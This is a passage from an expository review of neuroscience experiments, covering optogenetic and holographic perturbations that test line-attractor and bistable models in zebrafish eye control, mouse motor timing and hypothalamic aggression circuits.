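The near absence of an effect on the right is less informative than it seems. In hindbrain recordings, halorhodopsin had reduced a neuron's firing roughly in proportion to its rate. The left population fires slowly when the eyes point right, so the light removes little activity. A model in which activity returns perpendicularly to the line would therefore also predict a smaller effect there, though not one close to zero.

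### Excitation above the line

The excitatory pulses lasted 100 milliseconds, and the results of 19 recordings contradicted the model. When the fish had been looking left, the eyes moved further left for a moment and then returned almost to where they had been, but the model predicted that they would stay further left. When the fish had been looking right, the eyes moved left, towards the centre, but the model predicted that they would not move.

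The momentary movement suggests that the light did activate the left population even where it had no lasting effect, and that the circuit then reversed the change. This would be harder to argue if the eyes had not moved at all.

Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that the flow differs on the two sides of the line. Inhibition lowers the sum of the two activities below β, and excitation raises it above β. Below the line, the more active population keeps its level and the less active one rises, as in the independent-line-attractor model. Above the line, the less active population keeps its level and the more active one falls. Every lasting movement is therefore towards the centre, or null position, so they named this the null-position model.

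The table compares the lasting effects of pushes on the left population. The model rows use pushes of 1 unit in the simplified circuit with β = 10, and "same λ" means any shared value below 1.

| Model or animal | Inhibition, eyes left | Inhibition, eyes right | Excitation, eyes left | Excitation, eyes right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same λ in every neuron | 1 right | 1 right | 1 left | 1 left |
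| Independent line attractors | 2 right | None | 2 left | None |
| Null position | 2 right | None | None | 2 left |
| Zebrafish larvae | Right | Little or none | Little or none | Left |

The columns for inhibition don't distinguish the second model from the third. An experimenter who only silenced neurons, however often or precisely, would have had no reason to reject the independent-line-attractor model.

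The result also shows a limit of the linear equation for small pushes, d' = J d. In a linear system, reversing a push reverses its effect, so excitation should have had its largest effect at the same gaze angles as inhibition, but in the larvae it had its largest effect at the opposite angles. A difference in strength between the two kinds of pulse could not explain this, because weakening a push in a linear system shrinks its effect at every gaze angle and doesn't move the largest effect to the other half of the range. Close to this line attractor, a single matrix J cannot describe both sides of the line, and neither can a single selection vector.

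### A line that leaks towards its centre

The null-position model needs strong self-excitation and only weak inhibition between the two sides. This agrees with goldfish experiments in which cutting the connections across the midline reduced the range of eye movement but did not stop the persistent firing.

Noise also affects the memory differently in the two models. Suppose the fish is looking left and noise is equally likely to raise or lower either population by 1 unit. In the independent-line-attractor model, two of the four possible pushes have no lasting effect, one moves the eyes 2 units right and one moves them 2 units left, so on average the eyes stay where they are. In the null-position model, two pushes have no effect and the other two move the eyes 2 units right, so the memory drifts towards the centre by an average of 1 unit per push.

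Real larvae show a slow drift in this direction without any stimulation. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that this drift may be useful because it lets the eye muscles relax by default. They acknowledge that with enough noise, activity flows towards the centre from everywhere, and the circuit behaves more like a system with a single stable state than a line attractor. The null-position model is a line attractor only in the limit of very little noise.

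The drift gives the model limited support, because slightly mistuned connections would often produce a similar drift in other models. Gonçalves and colleagues also derived the null-position model from the same pulses that it explains. They propose exciting single neurons as an independent test. If neurons switch on and saturate as the models assume, each should be able to move the eyes only within a particular part of the range.

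### How much the eyes can reveal

The experiment's main weakness is its readout. The models describe two populations, but the researchers measured one eye angle (averaged over both eyes), and many combinations of X_L and X_R produce the same angle. To predict the eye movements, they had to assume how activity off the line translates into gaze. The eyes also respond slowly, with a time constant of about 200 milliseconds, so the slow return after a pulse may reflect the muscles more than the neurons.

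Many of the larvae that carried halorhodopsin rarely moved their eyes, and the researchers used only the best-behaved 20% or so of those they mounted. They excluded five animals from the main analysis because the light affected them much less than it did the others. Excluding them probably made the average effects larger, but it is hard to see how it could have produced opposite patterns for inhibition and excitation.

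The light was not specific to the integrator either. Both excitatory and inhibitory neurons throughout the area carried the light-sensitive proteins, and light from the fibre may have reached neurons that send input to the integrator. In earlier recordings from the same strains, the light silenced more than 80% of the cells with halorhodopsin and raised the firing of more than 90% of the cells with channelrhodopsin, so a complete reversal of its intended effect is unlikely.

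Gonçalves and colleagues simulated excitation that also reached neurons projecting to the integrator, to check the effect of stray stimulation. They tried excitatory and inhibitory inputs to either side, at half the strength of the direct stimulation. In all four cases, only the null-position model resembled the data. A model halfway between the other two moved the eyes left over most of the range.

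Very bright light had effects that the null-position model doesn't explain. Strong excitation of the left side moved the eyes towards the centre even when the fish was looking left, and strong inhibition also caused small movements towards the centre when it was looking right. The researchers left these trials out of the model and analysed the dimmest pulses separately, where the original pattern held. That is reasonable for a model of the flow close to the line, but the model can't be relied on to predict the response to a large perturbation.

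### Which mechanisms the pulses did not test

Gonçalves and colleagues compared only models that contain a line of stable states, so the experiment distinguished between kinds of line attractor but did not test line attractors against feedforward chains. A feedforward chain could also produce a shift that lasts for a second, and the size of the shift would depend on which stages the light reached.

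The pulses provide evidence against a leaky integrator that merely follows steady input from elsewhere. With such an integrator, the eyes should have returned to their previous position soon after each pulse, provided the light had not affected the source of the input. In half of the range, they did not return. But the argument fails if the light did affect the source, and the experiment can't rule that out.

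Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the properties of individual cells may also help sustain the firing. After researchers disrupt the connections on one side of the integrator, the firing usually drifts with a time constant of more than one second, much longer than an ordinary neuron retains its input. The group left such cellular mechanisms out of its models because too little is known about them.

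The neurons also differ in how long their activity persists. Miri, Daie and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial gradients and multidimensional dynamics in a neural integrator circuit*, used optical recording to measure how quickly each cell's firing decayed in larval zebrafish, and found that the time constants varied about tenfold. If a single line attractor accounted for all the slow activity, the cells' firing should decay at the same rate. The spread suggests that the circuit has several slow patterns of activity, which two population totals cannot represent.

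### Feedback in the wiring diagram

Later studies looked for feedback in the anatomy. Using electron microscopy, Vishwanathan found the first conclusive evidence of synapses between integrator neurons, which modelers had assumed in recurrent models for decades. Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (*Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, 2024) then reconstructed a much larger wiring diagram of the larval zebrafish brainstem, with 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses.

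A clustering algorithm divided the strongly interconnected neurons into one module for body movements and another for eye movements. The eye-movement module contained two smaller modules, one for each eye. Each of these had a cycle of three blocks, in which the first block drives the second, which drives the third, which drives the first. *Cyclic structure with cellular precision in a vertebrate sensorimotor neural circuit* reports that cycles of three individual cells are also far more common in the eye-movement module than expected by chance, whereas the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is approximately feedforward.

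A network with such loops can still work as a hidden chain, but only if the loops' effects cancel, as excitation and inhibition did in the earlier two-population example. They cannot cancel if every integrator neuron excites neurons on its own side and inhibits those on the other. A loop within one side is then purely excitatory. A loop that crosses the midline must cross back, and its two inhibitory steps together act as excitation.

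This is a stronger argument against a hidden chain than the light pulses provide, but it depends on which neurons are excitatory, which Vishwanathan's earlier study inferred from the cells' positions and axon paths. The argument also doesn't show that the loops are strong enough to hold the gaze for several seconds.

Vishwanathan and colleagues then built a network model from the wiring diagram and a few constraints from physiology. Its predictions of how neurons encode eye position agreed statistically with calcium imaging, which measures activity through a fluorescent signal. Because the connections came from anatomy, this agreement is more informative than a good fit to the activity would be, but it is still a comparison with normal behaviour. The wiring diagram also covers only one side of the brain, so it can't show whether inhibition across the midline is as weak as the null-position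 model requires.

A project described in the grants database Grantome would combine these approaches in the same larvae. The researchers propose to perturb the integrator pseudo-randomly while imaging its neurons, then reconstruct the wiring of the same brain and fit one attractor model to both sets of data. Imaging after each perturbation would let them track both populations' return to the line, a return that Gonçalves and colleagues had to infer from eye movements.

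## Silencing frontal cortex and striatum and recording the recovery

In the zebrafish experiments, the researchers had to infer the circuit's state from the eyes alone. In mice, several groups have briefly silenced part of the brain with light while recording its neurons, so they could see what state the activity resumed from when the light went off. Most of this work concerns the anterolateral motor cortex (ALM), a premotor area that prepares licking movements. The most recent work also involves the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that receives much of its output.

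### Where the activity resumes

Yang, Inagaki and colleagues (2025), in *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, worked out how activity should recover after silencing if it ramps up until it triggers a movement. Suppose the ramp rises by 0.5 per second and the mouse licks when it reaches 1, which normally takes two seconds. The experimenter silences an area from 0.6 seconds, when the ramp is at 0.3, to 1.2 seconds.

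| Role of the silenced area | Ramp when activity resumes | Time of lick | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a ramp that another area generates | 0.6 | 2.0 s | None |
| Supplies the input that an integrator elsewhere adds up | 0.3 | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Is the integrator, and silencing lowers its sum by 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Is the integrator, and silencing erases its sum | 0 | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |

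One area can have two of these roles. If it supplies an integrator's input and also follows the integrator's output, its own activity collapses during the silencing, then jumps back to 0.3 and continues from there.

With discrete attractors, the activity should instead settle in one of a few stable states, such as one for each movement the animal might be planning.

### One hemisphere restores the other

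Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced ALM in mice that were planning a movement. Many ALM neurons fire at different rates depending on which movement the mouse is about to make, a difference known as selectivity. The activity patterns that drive specific movements quickly recovered after the researchers silenced a large part of ALM in one hemisphere, but selectivity did not recover after they silenced ALM in both.

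The silenced hemisphere therefore seems to recover the plan from the other one. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the fibres that connect the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain preparatory activity without the other.

A small model behaves the same way. Suppose each hemisphere follows the bistable rule used earlier, x' = x − x³, plus 0.2 times the difference between the other hemisphere's activity and its own. Both start at +1, which represents one of two possible plans. If the experimenter holds the left hemisphere at 0, the right one falls only to about 0.89 and pulls the left one back to +1 after the release. Holding both at 0 erases the plan. Without the coupling, each hemisphere would still stay at +1 when unperturbed.

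Two line attractors with the same coupling would recover less well. While the left hemisphere is held at 0, the right one drifts down to 0.67 over two time units. Both then settle at about 0.34, a third of the plan's original strength. A full recovery therefore fits discrete attractors better, although a line attractor could also recover fully if the silenced hemisphere had little influence on the intact one.

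The loss of selectivity after two-sided silencing is harder to interpret because selectivity compares averages over many trials. It would vanish if the mouse had no plan on any trial, or if the activity settled at random into one plan or the other on each trial.

### Two end points

In work published in 2019 and described in the Simons Foundation article, Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and collaborators at the Janelia Research Campus tested for discrete attractors in ALM. They first had to address the possibility that single cells sustain their own firing.

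An electrode inside a neuron can record the voltage between spikes and inject current. If the neuron's own channels sustain its firing, holding its voltage down should eliminate the memory signal. If the signal comes from other neurons, the voltage should still depend on the planned movement, as the voltage of silenced goldfish neurons still followed eye position. Inagaki's group concluded that the memory depends on the dynamics of the network.

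During the delay before the movement, ALM activity moved towards one of two end points, depending on which way the mouse was going to lick. An outside input that differed between the two directions could have produced this pattern, so the group used light to shift the activity briefly. The activity usually returned to the end point it had been heading for, but it occasionally went to the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

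The bistable rule shows why the occasional switches matter. Suppose a disturbance leaves the activity at 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 on three trials.

| Activity at release | Bistable network, 2 time units later | Bistable network, 5 time units later | Integrator without further input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −0.1 |

A leaky network with an undisturbed outside input would undo all three shifts. Only the bistable network corrects most shifts completely and turns the rest into complete errors. The wrong licks matter because they show that the new end point meant the same thing to the animal as it does on ordinary trials.

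The task had only two possible answers, so a memory with two stable states was enough. The result doesn't show that ALM would use discrete attractors to remember a quantity that varies continuously, such as a time.

It also doesn't show that the attractors are inside ALM. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of optogenetic studies, describes an experiment in which silencing the thalamus stopped almost all spiking in ALM. Silencing ALM also greatly reduced spiking in the thalamus. The two end points may therefore belong to a loop through both regions.

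### Decisions that flip in rats

A bistable network can also explain some effects of silencing in rats. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) studied rats that had to accumulate auditory evidence before choosing a side. Neuronal firing in both the frontal orienting fields and the posterior parietal cortex follows the accumulated evidence. Inactivating the frontal area substantially impaired these decisions, but inactivating the parietal area had little effect on them.

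Erlich and colleagues fitted a detailed model of the decision process to the rats' choices. The impairment from silencing frontal cortex looked most like damage to the output of an accumulator, after the evidence had been added up. Activity in the area resembled a running sum of the evidence, but the area did not seem to be computing that sum.

Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2017), in *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making*, then looked for a circuit that would behave like this, using a network of two nodes, one for each choice. Depending on its connections, this network can add up evidence, sort it into one of two categories, or remember a decision. They concentrated on a bias towards one side that did not depend on the stimulus, and found that a bistable network storing the decision could account for it.

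Suppose silencing one side of the brain flips 40% of stored "right" decisions to "left". Suppose also that an alternative mechanism shifts the evidence towards the left before the rat decides, enough to have the same effect on the hardest trials.

| Trial | Choices to the right, normally | If stored decisions flip | If the evidence shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong evidence for right | 95% | 57% | 87% |
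| No evidence either way | 50% | 30% | 30% |

Behaviour on easy trials best shows whether silencing shifts the evidence or disrupts a decision the rat has already stored, because strong evidence protects the decision only in the first case.

This is useful evidence about the stage at which the frontal area acts, but weaker evidence about its dynamics. Piet and colleagues mainly modelled the effects of drugs, which silence an area for a long time, so there was no recovery to observe. Yang and colleagues point out that prolonged silencing is especially poor at distinguishing between models of how several areas interact.

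### The same ramp in cortex and striatum

Yang and colleagues combined brief silencing with recordings from both cortex and striatum. Their mice heard a tone and had to wait before licking for water. The required wait was between one and three seconds and changed every 30 to 70 trials, but the mice got no signal indicating its length. Licking too early ended the trial without a reward.

The mice adjusted to a new wait within about ten trials. They tended to lick earlier after a reward and later after a failure, which makes sense because failures came from licking too soon.

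In both ALM and the striatum, many neurons ramped up their firing until the lick, and the ramp was steeper when the mouse licked earlier. On most trials, a decoder could estimate the time remaining before the lick from either area, and the two estimates varied together from trial to trial. The recordings included 4,467 neurons in ALM and 1,972 in the striatum, but they did not show which area generated the ramp, since either could have generated it and passed it to the other.

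The recordings did suggest where the slope of the ramp might come from. Some ALM neurons fired steadily between trials at a rate that depended on when the mouse had last licked and whether it had received a reward. This activity predicted the next lick time as early as two seconds before the tone and stepped up when the tone began. Adding up a steady signal gives a ramp, and a stronger signal gives a steeper one. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed that an integrator somewhere in the brain adds up this signal from ALM.

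A fainter tone produced a smaller step in ALM activity, a shallower ramp and a later lick, while a louder tone had the opposite effects. This supports integration but doesn't show where the integrator is.

### Silencing the cortex pauses the ramp

Yang and colleagues silenced ALM in both hemispheres by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons, which shut down the neurons around them. The light came on 0.6 seconds after the start of the tone and stayed on for 0.6 seconds. In 14 mice, this delayed the median lick by 0.47 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.56).

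That delay is a little shorter than the light pulse, but the light dimmed gradually over its last 0.3 seconds. If its effect weakened in proportion, the pulse was equivalent to 0.45 seconds of full silencing, which matches the delay well. The match was poorer in a separate experiment with three mice, where the light lasted 1.2 seconds, including 0.2 seconds of dimming at the end, and the delay was only 0.79 seconds. The timer may not stop completely, and Yang and colleagues describe the effect as a "pause or slowdown".

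ALM activity almost disappeared while the light was on. It then quickly returned to about its level before the silencing and began to ramp again at a similar speed. If ALM merely followed a timer that the silencing did not affect, its activity would have jumped ahead to the original trajectory. If ALM were the only integrator, its activity should not have returned to the earlier level.

Some other part of the brain must have kept the value while ALM was silent. Yang and colleagues recorded from the striatum in seven mice during the silencing. About 60% of its neurons fired less, and its average ramp activity dropped sharply. However, trials with higher activity before the light still tended to have higher activity during it, and the remaining activity still predicted when the mouse would lick.

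Yang and colleagues explain this with two kinds of input from ALM to the striatum. One pushes the striatum's state along the direction of the ramp, and an integrator adds this input up. The other pushes it across that direction, which raises the overall firing rate without changing how much time the activity represents. Silencing ALM removes both inputs, so the striatum's activity drops and its position along the ramp stops changing. When ALM recovers, the striatum returns to its previous firing level and the ramp continues.

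A researcher who measured only the drop in average firing would have concluded that silencing ALM had wiped out the timer in the striatum.

### Inhibiting the striatum rewinds it

The striatum has two main types of output neuron, one with D1 dopamine receptors and the other with D2. Inhibiting the D2 neurons, or both types together, made the mice lick while the light was on, so Yang and colleagues could not use either method to study timing. They instead inhibited the D1 neurons in the part of the striatum strongly connected to ALM.

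A pulse of the same length at the same point in the trial delayed the median lick by 1.0 second in six mice, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.4 seconds. Even the lower end is longer than the pulse. The mice also failed to lick on more trials, and the delay was calculated without those trials, so it may understate how far the inhibition set the timer back.

The neural activity also changed differently. The ramp in the striatum declined gradually during the pulse, although the neurons that the light directly inhibited fell silent within 50 milliseconds. After the pulse, the ramp resumed from this lower level. The activity stayed close to patterns that occur on ordinary trials and moved slightly backwards through them. Yang and colleagues made these striatal recordings while inhibiting only one hemisphere, which delayed licking about half as much as inhibiting both.

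Inhibiting D1 neurons on both sides also made the ramp in ALM decline slowly and resume from a lower level. Only 17% of ALM neurons fired significantly less during the inhibition, and 18% fired more. The D1 neurons are therefore not an important source of excitation for ALM in general, and their effect on the ramp was much more specific.

Inhibiting the striatum does not appear to act simply by silencing ALM weakly. When Yang and colleagues silenced ALM with a fifth of the usual light power, the ramp dropped slightly at once and began to recover while the light was still on, unlike the slow decline during striatal inhibition. Longer pulses increased the delay whichever area was inhibited, but they increased the number of trials without a lick only when it was the striatum.

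### Changing the moment of inhibition

Yang and colleagues compared the timer to an hourglass. Blocking the flow of sand pauses the hourglass and causes the same delay whenever it happens. Turning the hourglass over sends sand back, but only as much as has already fallen, so the delay can depend on when it is turned.

In the example with a ramp of 0.5 per second, suppose the inhibition lasts 0.6 seconds and can lower the ramp by up to 0.4. If it starts at 0.6 seconds, the ramp has reached 0.3 and can fall only to zero, which delays the lick by 1.2 seconds. If it starts at 0.9 seconds, the ramp falls from 0.45 to 0.05, which delays the lick by 1.4 seconds. If the inhibition only paused the ramp, the delay would be 0.6 seconds in both cases.

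The experiment used the same two starting times. When the researchers inhibited D1 neurons, the distributions of lick times differed significantly in 6 of 7 sessions, in the direction that rewinding predicts. When they silenced ALM, this happened in only 3 of 15 sessions, and one session differed in the opposite direction.

They also calculated the hazard rate, the chance that the mouse licks at a given moment if it hasn't licked yet. A timer that has only paused can be close to its threshold when it restarts, so some licks should follow soon, whereas a timer that has gone backwards needs time to climb first. The hazard rate recovered fully after ALM silencing but was at zero when the D1 inhibition ended, as the hourglass model predicts.

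### Rebound and other side effects of the light

When strong silencing of the cortex ends, the neurons often fire a burst of spikes, known as rebound activity. In a licking task, this burst can trigger a lick. It can also move the circuit to a new state, and the researcher might then mistake the effect of the burst for the circuit's own recovery.

Yang and colleagues limited the silencing to 0.6 seconds and dimmed the light gradually to reduce rebound. The rebound still grew stronger over repeated sessions, probably because the brain adapted, so they analysed only the first two days of ALM silencing in each mouse and the first day of striatal inhibition. On some trials they omitted the tone and measured how often the mouse licked just after the light went off, when it had no reason to lick other than the rebound.

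Mice might also notice the light and change their behaviour, so a separate lamp flashed on every trial, with or without silencing. Silencing each area before the tone had no clear effect on when the mice licked, so the delays were not due to a general after-effect of the light.

It is harder to know how much of the striatum the light reached. In recordings next to the optical fibre, 9 of 25 output neurons fired significantly less. Only about half of the 25 should have been D1 neurons, so Yang and colleagues estimate that the light inhibited roughly 70% of the D1 neurons near the fibre. They saw no rebound, but the sample is small.

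### When another area has a copy

Redundancy is a more basic difficulty for silencing experiments, because a silenced area may recover its activity from a copy elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested for such a copy by silencing both hemispheres, but the copy could be in a different area.

In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, the researchers disrupted the cerebellum's output by activating its Purkinje cells with light. ALM's preparatory activity recovered rapidly afterwards, even when they disrupted the output on both sides. They suggest that other cortical areas or the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, may have supplied the missing information.

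The speed of recovery also affects whether silencing changes the animal's behaviour. *Cortical feedback loops bind distributed representations of working memory* compares silencing a premotor area, M2, with silencing a visual area, AM, at the start of a memory delay. Silencing M2 increased errors when the delay was shorter than 1.6 seconds but not when it was longer, because the memory signal then had time to recover. An experiment with only long delays would have missed this effect. Silencing AM increased errors after both short and long delays, and the signal did not recover.

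In the timing task, silencing ALM before the tone did not erase what the mouse had learned from earlier trials. Yang and colleagues infer that several areas store this information. The ramp seems less redundant, because it did not recover quickly after they inhibited the striatum. If an independent timer had been running elsewhere, the ramp should have caught up with it.

An area's role can also change with the task. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a cue told mice when to lick. After brief silencing, ALM activity returned to its original trajectory regardless of how strong the silencing was. In the timing task, stronger silencing caused a longer delay. The same area can therefore follow an outside signal in one task and supply an integrator in another, so a perturbation result from one task may not hold in another.

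### An integrator below the cortex

Yang and colleagues conclude that the integrator is below the cortex and includes the striatum, areas between the striatum and ALM, or both. They doubt that the D1 neurons could integrate alone, because the striatum consists mostly of inhibitory neurons with few connections to one another. They suggest a loop from the striatum through the substantia nigra and the thalamus, in which inhibiting an inhibitory area works as positive feedback.

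The difference between a pause and a rewind doesn't by itself show which area is the integrator. Suppose an integrator receives an input of 1.5 from one area and −1 from another, so its sum grows at a rate of 0.5. Silencing the first area leaves an input of −1, and the sum falls. Silencing an area that only supplies input can therefore cause a rewind if that area normally supplies more than the net input. Yang and colleagues allow for this, writing that the D1 neurons may either belong to the integrator or provide input to it.

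A loop through the thalamus would also have to preserve the timer's value while ALM is silenced. *Light Up the Brain* describes an experiment in which silencing ALM greatly reduced spiking in the thalamus. The remaining activity may be enough to preserve the value, as it seems to be in the striatum, but recordings from the thalamus during the timing task would test this better.

The results also leave open how the integrator works, because both a positive-feedback loop and a feedforward network would fit them. When Yang and colleagues simulated a subcortical feedforward network that received input from ALM and sent output back to it, silencing the simulated ALM also paused the representation of time.

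The ten-stage chain described earlier shows why a pause is weak evidence for feedback. If the chain receives a constant input of 1, the sum of its stages reaches 2 after two time units. If the input then stops for one time unit, the sum stays at 2 because almost nothing has reached the end of the chain. The sum rises again when the input returns, as a line attractor's would. The chain and the line attractor would differ only if the interruption lasted long enough for the chain to empty, or if the perturbation affected particular stages.

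Inhibiting all the D1 neurons near a fibre can't target particular stages. Researchers have been more selective in ALM, where they can stimulate small groups of neurons, but the timing experiments suggest that the integrator for this task lies deeper in the brain.

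## Stimulating chosen neurons along and across a line attractor

Light from an optical fibre pushes neural activity in a direction that the experimenter barely controls. Theory can still predict the effect of such a push, and Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues (2022) tested one prediction in *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*. They studied the medial habenula, a small structure deep in the mouse brain. Some neurons there that express the gene *Tac1* fire increasingly strongly as a mouse collects rewards during a session. A recurrent network fitted to their activity contained a line attractor, and each reward moved the network's state a little further along it.

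An arbitrary push moves activity almost entirely across such a line, so Sylwestrak and colleagues expected a brief flash of light on the *Tac1* neurons to disturb their activity without adding to the running total. The recordings matched this prediction. Some cells took seconds to return to their earlier firing rates, but only rewarded trials contributed to the ramp.

This is weak evidence for a line attractor, because a population that follows a reward count kept elsewhere would also recover from a flash. Sylwestrak and colleagues raise this possibility, and also point out that rewards might gradually change the cells' synapses or excitability, which would produce a ramp without a line attractor. They suggest stimulating individually chosen neurons in the direction of the selection vector, which should move the state along the line.

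The fruit fly's internal compass is a continuous attractor laid out as a physical ring of neurons. In 2017 Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to replace the heading stored in the ring with an artificial one, which the circuit then maintained. The fly's anatomy makes this much easier, because choosing a direction in state space only requires choosing a place on the ring. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, describe the fly compass as the only continuous attractor that anyone had directly pushed activity along before their own experiment in mice.

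### A mouse that watches a fight

Vinograd and colleagues studied the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, where neurons with an oestrogen receptor help control aggression. The same laboratory had reported in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) that the activity of these neurons follows an approximate line attractor in male mice, and that the position along it may represent how aggressive the mouse is. That conclusion came from a fitted model, and such a model can contain a line attractor even when the circuit is a long chain.

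Holographic stimulation requires the mouse's head to be fixed in place, which prevents it from fighting, so the researchers had the mouse watch a fight instead. In freely moving mice, they had found that about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor did so during both fighting and watching. The head-fixed mouse stood on a treadmill behind a perforated screen while an aggressive mouse attacked two intruders in turn, for about a minute each.

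The researchers then fitted a recurrent switching linear dynamical system with two latent variables to the recording. This model divides the activity into a few regimes and gives each its own linear rule for how the latent variables change. In all nine mice, the first variable, x₁, changed slowly, ramping up while an intruder was present and decaying afterwards. The second, x₂, responded quickly when an intruder arrived.

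The fitted model also gives each neuron a weight on each latent. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 on x₁, for example, becomes 0.9 units more active when x₁ rises by 1. Fitting took 15 to 20 minutes, so the researchers could find the neurons with the largest weights while the mouse was still under the microscope. They chose five neurons with large weights on x₁ (the slow neurons) and five with large weights on x₂ (the fast neurons), and replaced any that didn't respond to the light. The two kinds of neuron were not clustered in separate places, so light from an optical fibre could not have stimulated one kind without the other.

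The researchers stimulated the neurons after removing the other mice, with the observer in complete darkness. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

### Pulses that add up and pulses that fade

The next table gives the main results, which match the predictions for pushes along and across a line attractor.

| Neurons stimulated | During the pulse | Before the next pulse |
| --- | --- | --- |
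| Five slow neurons | Activity moves along the line | Activity has slipped back a little but is further along than before |
| Five fast neurons | Activity moves off the line | Activity is back near its starting point |
| Five fast neurons, after pulses to slow neurons | Activity moves off the line | Activity is back near the new position |
| Random neurons with no weight on either latent | Little movement along x₁ or x₂ | Little movement along x₁ or x₂ |

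In eight mice, successive pulses to the slow neurons produced higher peaks in x₁ until the effect saturated after the third pulse. The effects of pulses 8 seconds apart also added up, and the response grew with laser power. The stimulated neurons became about as active as they had been while the mouse watched the fight, so their activity was not artificially high. In seven mice, the effect of each pulse to the fast neurons disappeared before the next pulse.

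The combined experiment is the most informative. After the fast neurons were stimulated, the activity returned to wherever the earlier pulses to the slow neurons had left it. If the circuit had a single resting state, the activity should have returned to that state. Vinograd and colleagues conclude that different points along the line attract nearby activity.

But the line is only approximately stable. The slow latent decayed with a time constant of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, so 67% to 90% of a pulse's effect should remain after 20 seconds. Any process this slow would add up pulses that arrive every 20 seconds, whatever its mechanism. The results therefore establish that there is a slow direction and a fast direction, but finding the cause of the slowness requires separate evidence.

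Vinograd and colleagues interpret the saturation as evidence that the line has an end, but leak could account for part of it. With a time constant of 50 seconds, four pulses of size 1 would produce peaks of 1, 1.67, 2.12 and 2.42. The last step is less than half the size of the first, and an increase that small would be easy to miss in eight mice.

The experiment also does not rule out a row of closely spaced discrete attractors, though the graded response to laser power makes widely spaced ones unlikely.

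It is less clear what the position on the line represents. Stimulating either group of neurons caused no obvious change in behaviour, though a head-fixed mouse alone in the dark has little opportunity to show aggression. In male mice, these neurons' activity varies most with the intruder's sex. Males attack only other males, so a signal for aggressiveness is hard to distinguish from a signal for "male", as the 2023 paper acknowledges.

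### Cells that nobody stimulated

The x₁ measurement includes the stimulated neurons, so it could rise after every pulse even if those five neurons stored the signal on their own and had no effect on other neurons.

Suppose 50 neurons contribute equally to a line attractor and a pulse raises the activity of five of them by 1 unit. If the network has symmetric feedback, the activity redistributes until all 50 neurons are 0.1 units above their earlier level. If each neuron instead stores its own activity, the five stay 1 unit higher and the other 45 don't change. The total rises by 5 units either way, but recording the unstimulated neurons distinguishes the two cases.

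Vinograd and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the five stimulated neurons or any neuron within 50 micrometres of them, although stray light activated cells only up to about 15 micrometres away. The remaining slow neurons still added up the pulses. A decoder that used their activity could estimate how active the stimulated neurons were, and it was more accurate than one that used the fast neurons.

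The researchers also stimulated neurons one at a time. Pulses to 25 single slow neurons in eight mice raised activity in other slow neurons, and this activity then decayed slowly. The fast neurons barely responded. Pulses to 18 single fast neurons in seven mice had little effect on other fast neurons.

To estimate how densely the slow neurons influence one another, the researchers measured responses in 99 pairs of neurons from seven mice. They used the strongest response of any fast neuron to a slow one as a threshold. Responses exceeded it in about 36% of the pairs of slow neurons. These influences can be indirect, so the neurons in those pairs don't necessarily share a synapse.

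Repeated pulses to single fast neurons seemed to gradually raise the activity of slow neurons. Vinograd and colleagues describe this trend as not statistically significant, although one of the four comparisons they list has a p-value of 0.03. The trend deserves a closer look because fast neurons that drive slow ones would make the line attractor non-normal.

After the fight, x₁ decayed more slowly in mice whose slow neurons responded more strongly to one another (r² = 0.59 after the first pulse and 0.87 after the third). On its face, this suggests that stronger connections make the memory last longer.

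That interpretation has a problem, because the researchers measured the response as the area under a curve, which increases with both the strength and the duration of the response. If activity in a mouse's slow neurons decayed slowly for some unrelated reason, both measurements would be high. Still, one measurement came from the fight and the other from the pulses, so the correlation suggests that natural and artificial activity decay through the same process.

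### Synapses that act for 20 seconds

Most models of line attractors use fast excitatory synapses, whose effects last for a fraction of a second. Feedback through such synapses has to be extremely precise to hold a signal for minutes. Vinograd and colleagues express the network's time constant as

τₙ = τₛ / |1 − λ|

where τₛ is the time constant of a synapse and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, which measures the strength of the feedback.

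Suppose the network needs a time constant of 100 seconds. If the synaptic time constant is 0.1 seconds, λ must be 0.999. Making all the connections 1% too weak then reduces the network's time constant to about 9 seconds, and making them 1% too strong causes the activity to run away. If the synaptic time constant is 20 seconds, λ need only be 0.8, and the same errors change the network's time constant to 96 or 104 seconds.

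The researchers simulated 1,000 spiking neurons, 200 of which formed a more densely connected subnetwork. With excitation alone, the network matched the observed time constants only when the synapses acted for about 20 seconds and 8 to 12% of the possible connections in the subnetwork existed, well below the 36% they had estimated from the pulses. With added fast inhibition that grew with the activity of the whole network, the model could have a density of 36% and still use slow synapses. At this density, the network could not add up the pulses if its synapses acted for only 0.1 seconds.

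A synaptic effect lasting 20 seconds suggests that chemical messengers such as neuropeptides are involved, because they act through slow reactions inside the receiving cell. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues tested this by using gene editing to disrupt the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in the same population of hypothalamic neurons. The line attractor disappeared from the fitted dynamics, although overall activity fell only slightly.

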